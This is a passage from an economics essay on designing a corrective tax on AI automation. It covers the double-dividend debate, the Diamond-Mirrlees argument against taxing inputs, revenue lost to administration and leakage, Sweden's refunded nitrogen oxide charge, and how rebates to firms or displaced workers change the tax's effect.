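The estimate for wages is large. Over the whole period, a 10% lower wage bill went with about 6% less total tax revenue. This supports the reasoning behind the total-revenue formula, though not its exact numbers. Hötte and colleagues find that whether the wage bill falls depends on the technology and the stage of its spread. Robots went with lower labour income before 2008, but computers went with higher labour income, despite lower employment. They conclude that fears for public budgets may be short-sighted when they rest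 only on an early phase. AI is in an early phase now, so the robots' first decade may be the more relevant precedent, though evidence from industrial robots is only a limited guide to the effects of AI software.

### Could the tax pay for cuts in other taxes?

Supporters of carbon taxes have long hoped that these taxes could both reduce pollution and pay for cuts in other taxes that do harm. Economists call this the double dividend.

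A tax on wages does damage when it stops worthwhile work. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $100 to an employer, and the person would do it for $80. A 25.5% tax leaves the person $74.50, so they don't do the work and $20 of value is lost. If revenue from a pollution tax allowed a lower wage tax, people would do some of that work.

Lawrence Goulder, in *Environmental Taxation and the Double Dividend* (1995), distinguished two versions of the claim. The weak version is that using the revenue to cut a harmful tax is more efficient than returning it in equal payments to everyone, which few economists dispute. The strong version is that swapping the harmful tax for an environmental one costs nothing, even before counting the benefit of cleaner air.

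Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij had attacked the strong version a year earlier, in *Environmental Levies and Distortionary Taxation*. They argued that people work to buy things, so a tax on what they buy discourages work much as a wage tax does. Say a worker spends $20 on petrol and the government adds a 25% tax. If the worker then buys a fifth less, the tax raises $4, and the government can cut the wage tax by $4. But the worker has given up some petrol that was worth more to them than its untaxed price, a loss of about 50 cents. Working is therefore slightly less rewarding than before the swap, so people may work less, which would shrink the wage tax's base.

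They concluded that a government which already relies on wage taxes should usually set a pollution tax below the harm the pollution causes. In the simplest version of their model, if raising a dollar of revenue costs the economy $1.25, the tax on $100 of harm should be only $80.

This partly carries over to automation. An automation tax raises firms' costs, which may raise prices and so lower real wages for people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten. But unlike petrol, automation replaces labour, so taxing it raises the demand for labour, which can increase taxable earnings instead of reducing them.

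The effect may reverse the conclusion. When a firm automates a task in the example, the treasury loses 0.18 that the firm doesn't take into account. Adding this to the 0.35 that other firms lose would raise the corrective rate to about 0.53. (Cutting the wage tax would address part of the problem directly.) The reversal holds only while automation reduces taxable earnings. If AI moves people into better-paid work, the treasury gains from each automated task, and the corrective tax should again be lower.

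Goulder also allowed an exception to the standard reply. If the tax system already burdens one factor of production too heavily, a corrective tax can bring a second dividend by shifting the burden to the other. The United States looks like such a case, because it taxes labour more heavily than equipment. The MIT Stone Center reports that, in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the best rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Their second-best option, an automation tax of about 10%, would raise employment by 1.1%.

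In the same model, cutting taxes on labour is a better way to create jobs than taxing automation. By its estimate, the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 per job created. Combining lower capital taxes with an 11% automation tax would have reduced this to $67,000. Cutting labour taxes instead would have cost less than $46,000 per job and created more jobs.

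A government could also use the automation tax to pay for a cut in employers' payroll taxes. Both make workers cheaper relative to AI, so each can be smaller than the corrective tax alone. In the example, a charge of $11,375 on each automated task could fund a cut of $6,125 for each task that workers still do. Together they raise the cost of AI relative to workers by $17,500 per task, so firms automate 35% of their tasks, as they do under the corrective tax alone. This assumes that employers keep the tax cut instead of passing it on in higher wages. The cut would also use up all the revenue from the automation tax, leaving nothing to cover the $3.1 million shortfall in wage taxes or to compensate displaced workers.

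### The case against taxing inputs for revenue

An automation tax falls on something firms use to produce other things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees gave the classic argument against raising money that way in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971).

Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 and could earn the same elsewhere, while AI can do it for $80. If the government taxes the AI by $30, the firm keeps the worker. The government collects nothing, and the job uses $20 more of the economy's resources than necessary. If the government instead taxes the finished service by $10, the firm uses AI, the customer pays $90 and the treasury gets $10. The worker earns $100 in another job, so everyone is at least as well off as under the tax on AI.

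Diamond and Mirrlees proved more generally that even a government that has to use imperfect taxes should tax what households earn and buy rather than production, provided it can set those taxes freely and no pure profits escape tax. Input taxes also accumulate along a supply chain, because each firm passes the tax on in its price, which raises the next firm's costs.

The result is strong, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that prices reflect true costs. If the displaced worker can't find another job and other firms lose sales as a result, the full cost of using AI is more than $80, and a tax equal to the difference makes production more efficient. Korinek and Lockwood, who apply the standard advice to AI, say at the outset that their paper covers taxes used to raise revenue, not to steer behaviour. The second assumption is that the government can tax different kinds of work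 differently. The inequality arguments for robot taxes start from the fact that it can't.

What the theorem does rule out, if its conditions hold, is going beyond the corrective rate for the money. In the example, raising the tax from 0.35 to 0.44 would increase total revenue by 0.008 and reduce the firms' joint profit by 0.004, not counting the tax itself. Every extra dollar for the treasury would destroy 50 cents of profit on average, and much more close to the peak, where revenue hardly rises. (A standard that counts wages might still favour the higher rate, but for the sake of the workers and not the revenue.)

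### What Korinek and Lockwood would tax instead

Korinek and Lockwood's main answer to shrinking wage tax revenue is to tax consumption. Under a 25% consumption tax, someone with $125 to spend can buy goods worth $100, whether the money came from wages, dividends or past savings. They show that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on labour income plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, the tax still applies when the owners spend it, and it doesn't discourage firms from investing.

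One objection to a consumption tax is that it takes a larger share of income from poorer households, because they spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can make the tax progressive by taxing each household's income minus its savings, with higher rates on larger amounts. It can also use the revenue to support people with low incomes. Timing is a more awkward problem if the lost-sales argument is right. Owners who save most of their gains pay little consumption tax until they spend them, so this tax too would bring in less during the slump that an automation tax is supposed to prevent.

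They would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what was needed to get someone to undertake an activity. Examples include profits from market power in AI, from radio spectrum and from datasets that nobody else can copy. One way to tax rents is a cash-flow tax. If the rate is 30% and a company spends $100 on servers, it deducts the $100 at once and saves $30 in tax. The government has in effect paid for 30% of the servers and later takes 30% of what they earn, so an investment that was worth making before the tax is still worth making.

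For this to work, the government has to share losses as well as gains, which would mean sending cheques to failing start-ups. Korinek and Lockwood admit that this is difficult. They also point out that the tax office could easily mistake a very high return for a rent when it is a reward for taking a large risk.

Because AI's future is so uncertain, they also favour giving the public a stake in it. A state-owned investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund) could hold shares in AI companies. Its value would rise if AI took over most work and wage taxes fell. If AI disappointed, the fund would earn little, but the government would still have its wage taxes. An automation tax with a fixed charge per task offers some of the same insurance, because it collects more as AI gets cheaper. Unlike the tax, the fund wouldn't discourage automation.

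Korinek and Lockwood would directly tax robots and computing power only much further in the future, when AI systems produce most things and reinvest the proceeds without any human consuming them. They compare setting this tax to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

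## What is lost in collecting and paying out the money

At the corrective rate, the firm with 1,000 tasks pays $6.1 million a year. The tax office has to check that the firm counted its automated tasks correctly, and some agency has to find the workers who should receive the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave the cost of this work out of their model, though they expect the tax office to rely on mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy.

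Some of the $6.1 million will therefore go missing. How much that matters depends on where it goes.

### Money used up and money diverted

A tax inspector who spends a year auditing AI systems could have spent it on other useful work, so the inspector's salary is a real loss to the economy. The same is true of the accountant a firm hires to fill in the forms. Firms' compliance costs are easy to overlook because the money never passes through the treasury's accounts.

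Money misdirected through error or fraud still goes to someone. If the government sends $10,000 meant for a displaced worker to someone who left a job to go travelling, the worker is $10,000 worse off than intended, but the traveller is $10,000 better off.

Politicians can also divert money legally. In 2005, Denmark spent 13% of the revenue from its pesticide tax on its environment agency and on research, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers. In London, the law requires that net revenue from road charges go to transport (Greater London Authority, 2025). Drivers who would have preferred a refund may object, but the spending still benefits bus passengers.

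Leakage, ω, includes both the money that administration and compliance use up and the money spent on other things, such as buses. Displaced workers who are due compensation lose all of ω, because none of it reaches them. The economy as a whole loses only the part used up by administration and compliance.

In practice, the two kinds of leakage overlap. If lobbyists do $1 million worth of work to win a $3 million grant from the fund, the grant only changes hands, but the economy loses $1 million worth of work.

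Trying to prevent errors can also replace one kind of leakage with the other. Suppose a $100 million fund pays claims without checking them, and a fifth of the money goes to people whom AI did not displace. Checks that cost $8 million would halve that share to a tenth. Displaced workers would then get $82.8 million of the remaining $92 million, $2.8 million more than before. Total leakage would fall from 20% to 17.2%, but the economy would lose $8 million that it previously kept. The checks might still be worth it, since voters may not put up with a fund that pays the wrong people.

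### Okun's leaky bucket

In 1975, the American economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment about money lost in redistribution, which is quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*. The government takes an average of $4,000 from each of the richest 5% of families to help the poorest 20%. There are four times as many poor families, so each should get $1,000. But the government has to carry the money in a leaky bucket. If 10% leaks out, each poor family gets $900. Okun asked readers how much leakage they would accept, and said he would accept 60%, which would leave each poor family $400.

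His leak included administrative costs and changes in behaviour. The rich might work less because of the tax, and the poor because of the help. Counting these changes as leakage makes sense for an income tax, which isn't supposed to discourage work, but it would be a mistake for a corrective tax, which is supposed to change behaviour.

The firm with 1,000 tasks shows how large the mistake could be. A forecaster who ignored the firm's response would expect $12.25 million. If 15% of the actual receipts leak, $5.2 million gets through, less than half the forecast. Only $0.9 million of the shortfall is leakage. The other $6.1 million is tax that the firm avoided by automating less.

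Okun's point about incentives still applies to the people who receive the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that generous payments may make displaced workers less eager to retrain. The programme's running costs would not include this loss.

### Who pays the administrative costs

Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, calculated how much the best tax rate differs from the external cost when the tax is expensive to administer. In their model, each unit of a harmful activity does the same damage, and firms differ in how much they gain from it. The government returns the revenue in payments that don't affect anyone's behaviour, so only the resources used in administration count as a loss.

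Some of these costs are fixed for each firm, such as the cost of processing a form. Others rise with the amount of tax, because a firm will spend more on lawyers to dispute a larger bill. The best rate depends on the type of cost and on who pays it:

| | Fixed cost per firm | Cost that rises with the tax collected |
|---|---|---|
| The government pays | Above the external cost | Above or below the external cost |
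| Firms pay | Equal to the external cost | Below the external cost |

When the government pays a fixed cost for each firm it taxes, the best tax can be higher than the external cost. Suppose auditing a small firm costs $2,000, and the firm gains only $1,000 from using AI after paying a tax equal to the external cost. The firm will use AI, although society would be $1,000 better off if it didn't. A high enough tax would lead it to stop, which would save the cost of the audit. But the higher tax would also make other firms cut back too far, which limits how much the government should raise it. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, where the external cost is $5 per unit, the best tax is $5.56 if administration costs $10 per firm and $9.88 if it costs $50.

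If the small firm has to pay the $2,000 itself, it will give up AI without any extra tax. The government can then leave the rate equal to the external cost.

If firms have compliance costs that rise with the tax, the best tax rate is lower, because those costs act as an extra charge on the taxed activity. If firms in the automation example spend 15 cents on lawyers and record-keeping for every dollar of tax, the best rate falls from $17,500 per task to about $15,200. Firms also spend about $2,300 per task on compliance, so automating a task still costs them about $17,500 more than it would without the tax.

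When the government's administrative costs rise with the tax collected, the best rate depends on how strongly firms respond to the tax. Collecting less revenue reduces those costs, and that takes a lower rate if firms respond weakly but a higher one if they respond strongly. Polinsky and Shavell give an example of each, again with an external cost of $5. When administration uses up 10 cents of each dollar collected, the best tax is $3.11 with a weak response and $5.26 with a strong one. At 50 cents, the best taxes are $1.09 and $6.67.

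### The best automation tax when revenue leaks

The same calculation for the automation tax gives a simple formula. Let ω now stand only for the share of revenue that administration uses up. For each task that a firm has, a tax of τ raises joint profit, before counting the tax itself, by (*e*τ − τ²/2)/*k*. The tax collects τ(*x* − τ)/*k*, and a share ω of this disappears. The net gain is therefore

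[*e*τ − τ²/2 − ωτ(*x* − τ)]/*k*

The net gain is highest where a slightly higher tax would no longer increase it:

*e* − τ − ω(*x* − 2τ) = 0

Here, *e* is the harm avoided when firms automate one task fewer, and τ is the value to the firm of the task it gives up. The last term is the extra leakage caused by collecting more revenue. Solving for τ gives

τ = (*e* − ω*x*)/(1 − 2ω)

for ω below one half. With no leakage, this is simply *e*.

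The table shows the example with many firms, where *x* is 0.70 and *k* is 1, for different values of the external cost. ω is set at 15%, the loss Bayraktar assumes in a simulation.

| External cost | Best rate without leakage | Best rate with 15% leakage | Gain without leakage | Net gain with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
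| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.564 | 0.125 | 0.111 |

Leakage lowers the best tax rate when the external cost is below 0.35, the rate at which revenue peaks, and raises it when the external cost is above 0.35. In both cases, moving the rate further from the peak reduces the revenue collected, and so the amount lost. At the peak, a small change in the rate hardly affects revenue, so leakage is no reason to change it.

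The best tax rate depends on how much of the missing money is used up and how much goes to the wrong people. For an external cost of 0.20, the best rate is 0.136 if the full 15% of revenue is used up, but 0.183 if administration uses up only 5% and the other 10% goes to the wrong people. Bayraktar's 15% includes losses from politics, but the simulation treats all of it as resources used up, which probably overstates the damage.

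No tax is worthwhile if *e* is below ω*x*, which is 0.105 here. A very low tax prevents few tasks but collects money on almost all the rest. With an external cost of 0.10, for example, a tax of 0.01 raises joint profit by 0.00095 but wastes 0.00104 on administration.

### How much leakage the tax can survive

In the base example, the corrective tax raises joint profit by *e*²/(2*k*), or 0.061 per task. It collects 0.1225 and loses 0.018 of that, so the net gain is 0.043. For the firm with 1,000 tasks, the gain is $3.1 million, the loss is $0.9 million and the net gain is $2.1 million. Leakage of 50% would cancel the whole gain.

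That margin depends on the size of the external cost. The corrective rate breaks even when

ω = *e*/[2(*x* − *e*)]

With an external cost of 0.20, the corrective tax is worthwhile only if no more than 20% of the revenue is lost, though a lower tax would still be worthwhile with losses of up to 29%. With an external cost of 0.50, the corrective tax collects 0.10 and raises joint profit by 0.125, so it would be worthwhile even if administration used up all the revenue.

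In these figures, a dollar is worth the same whoever has it. Okun's 60% implies that a dollar for a poor family is worth as much as $2.50 from a rich one. A government that valued displaced workers' dollars over firms' by the same ratio, and paid all the remaining revenue to those workers, could accept 80% leakage in the base example. It would gain from the redistribution as well as from the correction.

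If leakage is above one half, the formula for the best rate no longer works. Moderate taxes are then the worst choice, because they collect the most money and therefore waste the most. The best policy is either no tax or a tax high enough to stop automation completely, which leaves no revenue to leak. Stopping automation is better than not taxing it only if the external cost is more than half of *x*.

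Leakage also weakens the case for taxing automation when the external cost is uncertain. Without leakage, a government that thought the external cost equally likely to be 0.35 or zero would choose a tax of 0.175, for an expected gain of 0.015. With 15% leakage, its best rate is 0.10 and its expected gain is 0.0035. Leakage removes over three-quarters of the expected gain, compared with 30% when the government is sure that the external cost is 0.35.

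Cheaper AI makes leakage more damaging because it enlarges the tax base without increasing the benefit of the correction. If AI were free, *x* would be 1. The corrective tax would still raise joint profit by 0.061 before leakage, but at 15% leakage the loss would rise from 0.018 to 0.034 and the best rate would fall to 0.286. The corrective tax would break even at 27% leakage instead of 50%.

Once integration is so cheap that the tax only raises money, the tax has no corrective benefit to offset the revenue lost in collecting and paying it out. With *k* at 0.35 and AI at its original cost, the firm with 1,000 tasks would pay $17.5 million a year, of which administration would take $2.6 million. A government might still want the revenue, but it could probably raise it more cheaply another way.

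### Costs that don't shrink with the base

When the loss is a share of revenue, a shrinking base limits it, and a tax that stops all automation loses nothing because it collects nothing. Fixed costs remain, because the tax office still has to check that firms aren't automating. It may have to check more carefully, since a firm that cheats now saves the whole tax on every task it hides.

Administrative cost as a percentage of revenue, the usual measure, is a poor guide to whether a corrective tax is well run, because it can rise as the tax shrinks its own base. Receipts from Ireland's plastic bag levy fell from a peak of €27 million to €1.4 million. If the levy had cost €1 million to run in both years, the cost would have risen from 4% of receipts to 71%, even though the levy was working better than before.

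Fixed costs also determine which firms are worth taxing. In the base example, the corrective tax gains about $3,060 a year for each task a firm has. If checking a firm costs $20,000 a year, the firm must have at least seven tasks for the gain to cover that cost. If another 15% of revenue is lost, it must have at least ten.

When the tax is low, firms must be much larger for it to be worthwhile. A 3% tax on AI spending gains only about $155 per task, so a firm would need around 130 tasks to cover the same $20,000. A government that cautiously tries a low rate first may therefore find that the tax isn't worth its running costs, even if a higher rate would be.

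The government could exempt small firms, but larger firms would then have a reason to send them work. An insurer could avoid the tax by sending its claims to an exempt contractor that does everything with AI, and other firms would lose the same sales as before.

If firms are identical and all continue to automate, the fixed cost of checking each one doesn't change the best tax rate, because the government has to check them all whatever the rate. The cost affects only whether the tax is worth having. Polinsky and Shavell's reason for a higher rate applies when firms differ and some are close to giving up AI altogether.

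### What collection costs in practice

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxide pollution is cheap to collect. Power stations, factories and other large combustion plants pay SEK 50 for each kilogram they emit. The charge came to about SEK 573 million in 2024, and administration cost the regulator about SEK 11 million, or 2%, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). The agency returns the rest to the plants based on how much energy they produce.

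It also held back SEK 20 million for appeals and corrections. This isn't a loss, because unused money goes into the next year's refunds. The 2024 refund included SEK 20 million left over from 2023.

The regulator's costs are low partly because the plants do most of the work. They measure their own emissions continuously and report them once a year. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, report a survey of 114 plants covering the years 1992 to 1996. It divides the total cost of the charge to society as follows:

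| Cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Reducing emissions | 50% |
| Increases in other pollutants | 23% |
| Monitoring by the plants | 20% |
| Distortions caused by the refund | 3% |
| Other administration by the plants | 2% |
| Administration by the regulator | 1% |

These are shares of the total cost, whereas the regulator's 2% in 2024 is a share of revenue. The plants spent about 22 times as much on monitoring and paperwork as the regulator spent on administration, so the government's accounts left out nearly all of the administrative cost.

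Monitoring cost each plant between SEK 140,000 and SEK 193,000 a year. At the original rate of SEK 40 per kilogram, the average plant owed roughly SEK 3 million, so monitoring added about 5% or 6% to its bill. A plant that produced only 25 gigawatt-hours, with average emissions for its output in 1992, would have owed about SEK 407,000, and monitoring would have added 34% to 47%.

Sweden therefore at first taxed only plants that produced at least 50 gigawatt-hours. It lowered the threshold to 40 in 1996 and to 25 in 1997, as monitoring became cheaper and the charge proved effective. In the charge's first three years, average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% among the plants that paid.

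Some of the money spent on monitoring also helped reduce emissions. About a third of the reductions cost little or nothing because plants achieved them by fine-tuning combustion, which continuous measurement made easier. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimate the total cost at SEK 25 to 40 per kilogram of emissions avoided. If a kilogram does at least SEK 40 of harm, as the original rate assumed, the charge was worthwhile even after counting the cost of monitoring.

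The charge's administrative costs have grown relative to revenue. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner wrote in 2010 that the regulator kept less than 1% of the money. In 2024 it kept about 2%. Inflation has probably raised the regulator's costs, while the charge has stayed at SEK 50 per kilogram since 2008.

Collecting many small payments can cost far more. Kingston Council's *Statement of Parking Revenue Account 2024/25* (2025) shows that the London borough took in £6.5 million from parking meters, permits and penalties and spent £4.0 million of it, or 61%, on running the system. Patrols and processing made up more than nine-tenths of that cost. The remaining £2.6 million of revenue went to concessionary fares.

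By the standard of the base example, 61% would be too much. But parking charges also keep spaces free for people who need them, a benefit not counted in the accounts. If drivers would otherwise fill the streets all day, a scheme could be worthwhile even if it used up all its revenue.

London's congestion charge also relies on small payments. Drivers paid £202.8 million between April 2024 and March 2025, according to FleetPoint's *Congestion Charge hike to net TfL extra £40m in 2026* (2025). At £15 a day, that is about 13.5 million daily charges, ignoring discounts and penalties. By contrast, Sweden collected its SEK 573 million from 288 sites.

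Not all drivers pay. Transport for London, which runs the scheme, told Highways Magazine that about 90% of liable drivers paid its newer tunnel charge in December 2025, and that the rate for the congestion charge was similar. The congestion charge is more than 20 years old, so some of the drivers who don't pay it must know about it. Pursuing non-payers adds to the cost of enforcement, although penalties bring some of the money back.

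An automation tax could resemble either system. If a few AI suppliers paid it on their sales, the tax office could check a small number of large accounts, much as Sweden's regulator does. At 2% leakage, the best rate for an external cost of 0.20 would be 0.194, so the government could almost ignore leakage.

A tax on each employer's automated tasks would be better targeted but much harder to run, because inspectors would have no equivalent of the meters in Sweden's chimneys to settle disputes. Firms would have good reason to argue, since each disputed task is worth $17,500 a year in tax at the corrective rate.

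## Who receives the rebate, and how the rule can undo or support the tax

The firm with 1,000 tasks pays $6.1 million, and 15% leakage leaves $5.2 million of that to hand out. Bayraktar lets the government distribute such revenue however it likes, equally or to chosen groups. The choice affects how much people receive, and some rules also change how much firms automate.

A firm deciding whether to automate one more task looks at the tax on that task and at anything the task adds to its own rebate. What deters it is the difference:

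effective rate = τ − the extra rebate the firm gets for automating one more task

If the firm's rebate has nothing to do with its own automation, the tax works in full.

### Returning the money to firms

The worst rule gives each firm its own payment back. If a firm recovers a share β of what remains of its payment after leakage, the effective rate is

τ(1 − β(1 − ω))

The table applies this to the example with many firms, where the effective rate should be 0.35 and ω is 15%:

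| Share returned (β) | Effective rate when τ is 0.35 | Automation | Tax needed for an effective rate of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 35% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 62% | 1.49 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 65% | 2.33 |

With a full refund, the firm's net tax per automated task is only ωτ, the revenue that is lost, so only that loss deters it from automating. The government could in principle make up for this by raising the tax to $116,667 per task and refunding $99,167, and the firm would then automate the right 35% of its tasks. But if administration used up the remaining $17,500 per task, the waste would be twice the gain from the correction.

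No government is likely to propose a full refund openly, but a fund that helped firms pay for new AI systems in proportion to the tax they had paid would come close to one.

Splitting the revenue equally among the firms in an industry is much safer. If we ignore leakage, a firm that automates one more task pays τ and raises its own refund by τ/*N*, so the effective rate is τ(1 − 1/*N*). The effective rate should equal the external cost, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), so the right tax is ℓ. With seven firms, that is 0.35, compared with 0.30 without the refund. If the government overlooked the refund and left the tax at 0.30, firms would automate 39% of their tasks instead of 35%.

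The equal split also solves an earlier problem. A uniform tax of 0.35 is too high for an industry with two firms, where the external cost is only 0.175. If those two firms share the revenue equally, each gets half of its own payment back and the effective rate is 0.175. A monopolist gets everything back and faces no tax at all, which is also right in the model. So the government could charge the same rate everywhere without counting competitors. (Leakage spoils this a little. With two firms and 15% leakage, the right tax is 0.30.)

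Alternatively, the government could divide each firm's payment among its rivals only. The firm's refund would then be independent of its own automation, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas require for their rebate, and the right tax would again equal the external cost. Either way, they point out, the money goes back to the firms that automate, and the displaced workers get none of it.

### Sweden's refund

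Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge is the best-known real example of returning a corrective tax to those who pay it. The revenue goes back to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. In 2024 the refund was SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, so a plant that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours received about SEK 861,000 regardless of its emissions. The plant owed SEK 880,000 if its emissions were average, for a small net loss, and SEK 440,000 if they were half the average, for a net gain of SEK 421,000.

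Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*, show that a plant in such a scheme cuts emissions until the next kilogram costs

*t*(1 − the plant's share of total output)

to remove, where *t* is the charge. This is the equal-split formula with a market share in place of 1/*N*. As Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson (2006), in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience*, put it, the incentive is essentially the same as under a tax as long as there are many producers. Sweden met this condition. No owner had produced more than 12% of the energy in any year, according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, so even the largest faced at least 88% of the charge.

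The refund weakens the charge in one way. A plain tax would make energy from dirty plants more expensive, so people would use less of it. The refund pays plants for each unit of energy they produce, which cancels most of that effect. Sterner and Höglund estimate that a plain tax would have reduced output by only 2% to 3%, so Sweden lost little by refunding the charge, but they warn that the loss could be large for greenhouse gases.

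Emissions per unit of energy halved between 1992 and 2007. In 2024 they were about 57% below where they started. Some of this might have happened anyway, but two comparisons suggest that the charge did much of the work. Smaller plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 had emission rates like those of the original plants in 1992, and their rates began to fall as soon as they had to pay. And while nitrogen oxide emissions from combustion in Swedish industry have halved since 1990, those from industrial processes that the charge doesn't cover have fallen by only about 18%. (Those may also be harder to cut.)

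Total emissions have fallen less than emissions per unit of energy. The plants in the scheme produced 77% more energy, partly because there were more of them, so total emissions stayed at around 15,000 tonnes a year until 2007. By 2024 they had fallen to about 11,500 tonnes. Emissions per unit of energy have barely improved since the early 2010s and were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2015. The refund has helped keep the charge in place for three decades, but it hasn't kept the rate up to date. The agency, Naturvårdsverket in Swedish, had already concluded in its report on 2021 that many companies had too little reason to cut further.

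The strongest argument for the refund is political. Sterner and Höglund doubt that Sweden could have introduced a tax of this size without it. France charged for the same pollutant from 1990 and spent the revenue on research and subsidies for cleaner equipment. It set the charge at about 1% of Sweden's because of concerns about competitiveness, and researchers found no effect on emissions. The low rate may not be the only reason, since France also didn't require continuous monitoring.

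Refunds still create losers. In 2024, 113 Swedish production units received more than they paid and 302 paid more than they received. Power and heating plants gained SEK 35 million as a group, while pulp and paper mills lost SEK 43 million. The complaints in the scheme's early years came from the paper industry, which asked for a separate scheme for each industry.

Copying this for automation would require a common measure of output, and insurance claims and haircuts have none. Revenue could stay within each industry, but the refund would then favour AI that produces more than the worker it replaces. If AI did 20% more per task, the extra output would earn the firm a refund of about 0.02, which would lower the effective rate only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33. Secrecy may be a bigger problem. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that plants sharing a refund have less reason to pass on what they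 learn about cutting emissions, since a rival's improvement shrinks everyone else's refund. A firm that discovered how to keep its staff productive alongside AI would have the same reason not to share its method.

### Paying everyone or paying displaced workers

If the money goes to people instead of firms, the effective rate is the full τ, except that with few firms, a little of the money returns to the taxed firm as sales (about 7 cents per dollar of tax with seven firms and no leakage). This is true whether the payment goes to everyone or only to displaced workers, but what can be promised to recipients differs greatly between the two.

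Suppose first that all the workers the industry had before AI share the revenue. Each gets (1 − ω)τ*a*, which is about 0.10 of a wage in the base example, or $5,200 a year. If only displaced workers share it, there are *a* of them for each original job, so each gets

(1 − ω)τ*a*/*a* = (1 − ω)τ

or about 0.30 of a wage. The automation rate has dropped out. When the tax deters automation, it removes a taxpayer and a claimant at the same time.

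The table keeps the tax at $17,500 per task and varies the cost of AI:

| Cost of AI per task | Automation with the tax | Payment if all original workers share | Payment if displaced workers share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 65% | $9,700 | $14,900 |
| $15,000 | 35% | $5,200 | $14,900 |
| $25,000 | 15% | $2,200 | $14,900 |
| $32,500 | 0% | $0 | No claimants |

In the example, a displaced worker has lost $35,000 a year after counting income from other sources. The general payment replaces 15% of that loss, while the targeted payment replaces 42%.

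The revenue peak doesn't matter for the targeted payment either. Raising the tax from $17,500 to $26,250 would reduce total revenue by a quarter, but each displaced worker would get $22,300 instead of $14,900, because half as many would lose their jobs. The worry that a corrective tax can't fund a permanent programme therefore applies mostly to programmes whose costs don't shrink with the tax base, such as a basic income. The cost of compensating displaced workers does shrink with it, at least in the model.

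Outside the model, the match holds only if each claimant's old task is still paying tax. It can fail in several ways:

- **Earlier displacement.** If the law exempts systems that firms installed before it passed, the workers those systems replaced have claims but bring in no revenue. If a firm automated 200 tasks before the law and 150 after it, and all 350 workers can claim, the payment falls to $6,400.
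- **Untaxed employers.** Small firms may be exempt, and others may hide their AI or use it abroad. If a quarter of displaced workers come from such firms, the payment falls to $11,200.
- **Firms that close.** A bankrupt firm stops paying tax, but its former workers still need the money.
- **Indirect job losses.** A café near a call centre may let its staff go when the call centre automates. Those workers lost their jobs through exactly the fall in spending that the tax is meant to address, yet nobody automated their tasks.

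Errors also occur in the other direction, because the tax on a task continues after its former worker has found a good job or retired. If half of the displaced workers recovered fully and stopped claiming, the fund could pay each remaining claimant twice as much.

The match also needs a fixed charge per task. A tax of 10% of AI spending would give each displaced worker about $1,300 in the first year. If the price of AI then fell 13-fold, as in the earlier example, the payment would fall to about $100, even though the worker's loss would be the same.

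### How the payments lower the rate

Displaced workers spend part of what they receive, so the payments replace some of the lost sales. In the terms of the model, they raise η. Each displaced worker gets (1 − ω)τ and spends a fraction λ of it on the industry's product, which reduces the loss per automated task to

ℓ − λ(1 − ω)τ

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax equal to the loss that remains. With many firms, this means

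τ = 0.35 − λ(1 − ω)τ, so τ = 0.35/(1 + λ(1 − ω))

With λ at 0.5, the tax is 0.233 without leakage and 0.246 with 15% leakage. Leakage raises the tax because less of the revenue reaches people who would spend it in the industry. At 0.246, the firm with 1,000 tasks would pay $12,300 per automated task instead of $17,500 and would automate 454 tasks instead of 350. Each displaced worker would get $10,400.

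This apparently free gain depends on a choice about what to count. If the government replaced the tax with a requirement that firms pay each displaced worker $11,667 a year directly, firms, workers and customers would be in the same position as with a tax of 0.233 and no leakage. Yet when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas analyse such severance payments, they find that too much automation remains. By their formula, the excess here would be 23 percentage points.

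The difference is that they count severance as a cost to firms when working out the best automation rate, but they don't count the tax that way. Either choice is defensible. A payment from a firm to a worker uses up no resources, which is a reason to leave it out. But the argument for the lower rate then includes the sales that the payment brings in but not its cost to firms.

Workers would have reason to object to the lower rate too. With no policy, the firm's workers lose $24.5 million a year. They lose $7.0 million with the tax at $17,500 and all the remaining revenue paid to displaced workers. With the reduced tax they lose $11.2 million, because more of them are displaced and each displaced worker receives less. A government that cares about workers as well as profits should therefore be slow to cut the tax when η has risen only because of the payments. The argument for a cut is stronger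 when η rises because people have found good jobs.

### Would displaced workers still look for work?

Generous payments may give displaced workers less reason to find new work, which economists call moral hazard. Someone who gets $14,900 while out of work gains only $15,100 by taking a $30,000 job. If the payments led displaced workers to earn 20% of their old wage instead of 30%, a third of the rise in η would disappear.

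Wage insurance reverses the incentive by paying people only once they have a job. If a worker who used to earn $50,000 takes a job at $30,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays them another $10,000 a year. In the base example, the tax could fund this because it provides $14,900 per displaced worker, enough to cover half the loss for anyone whose new job pays at least about $20,300.

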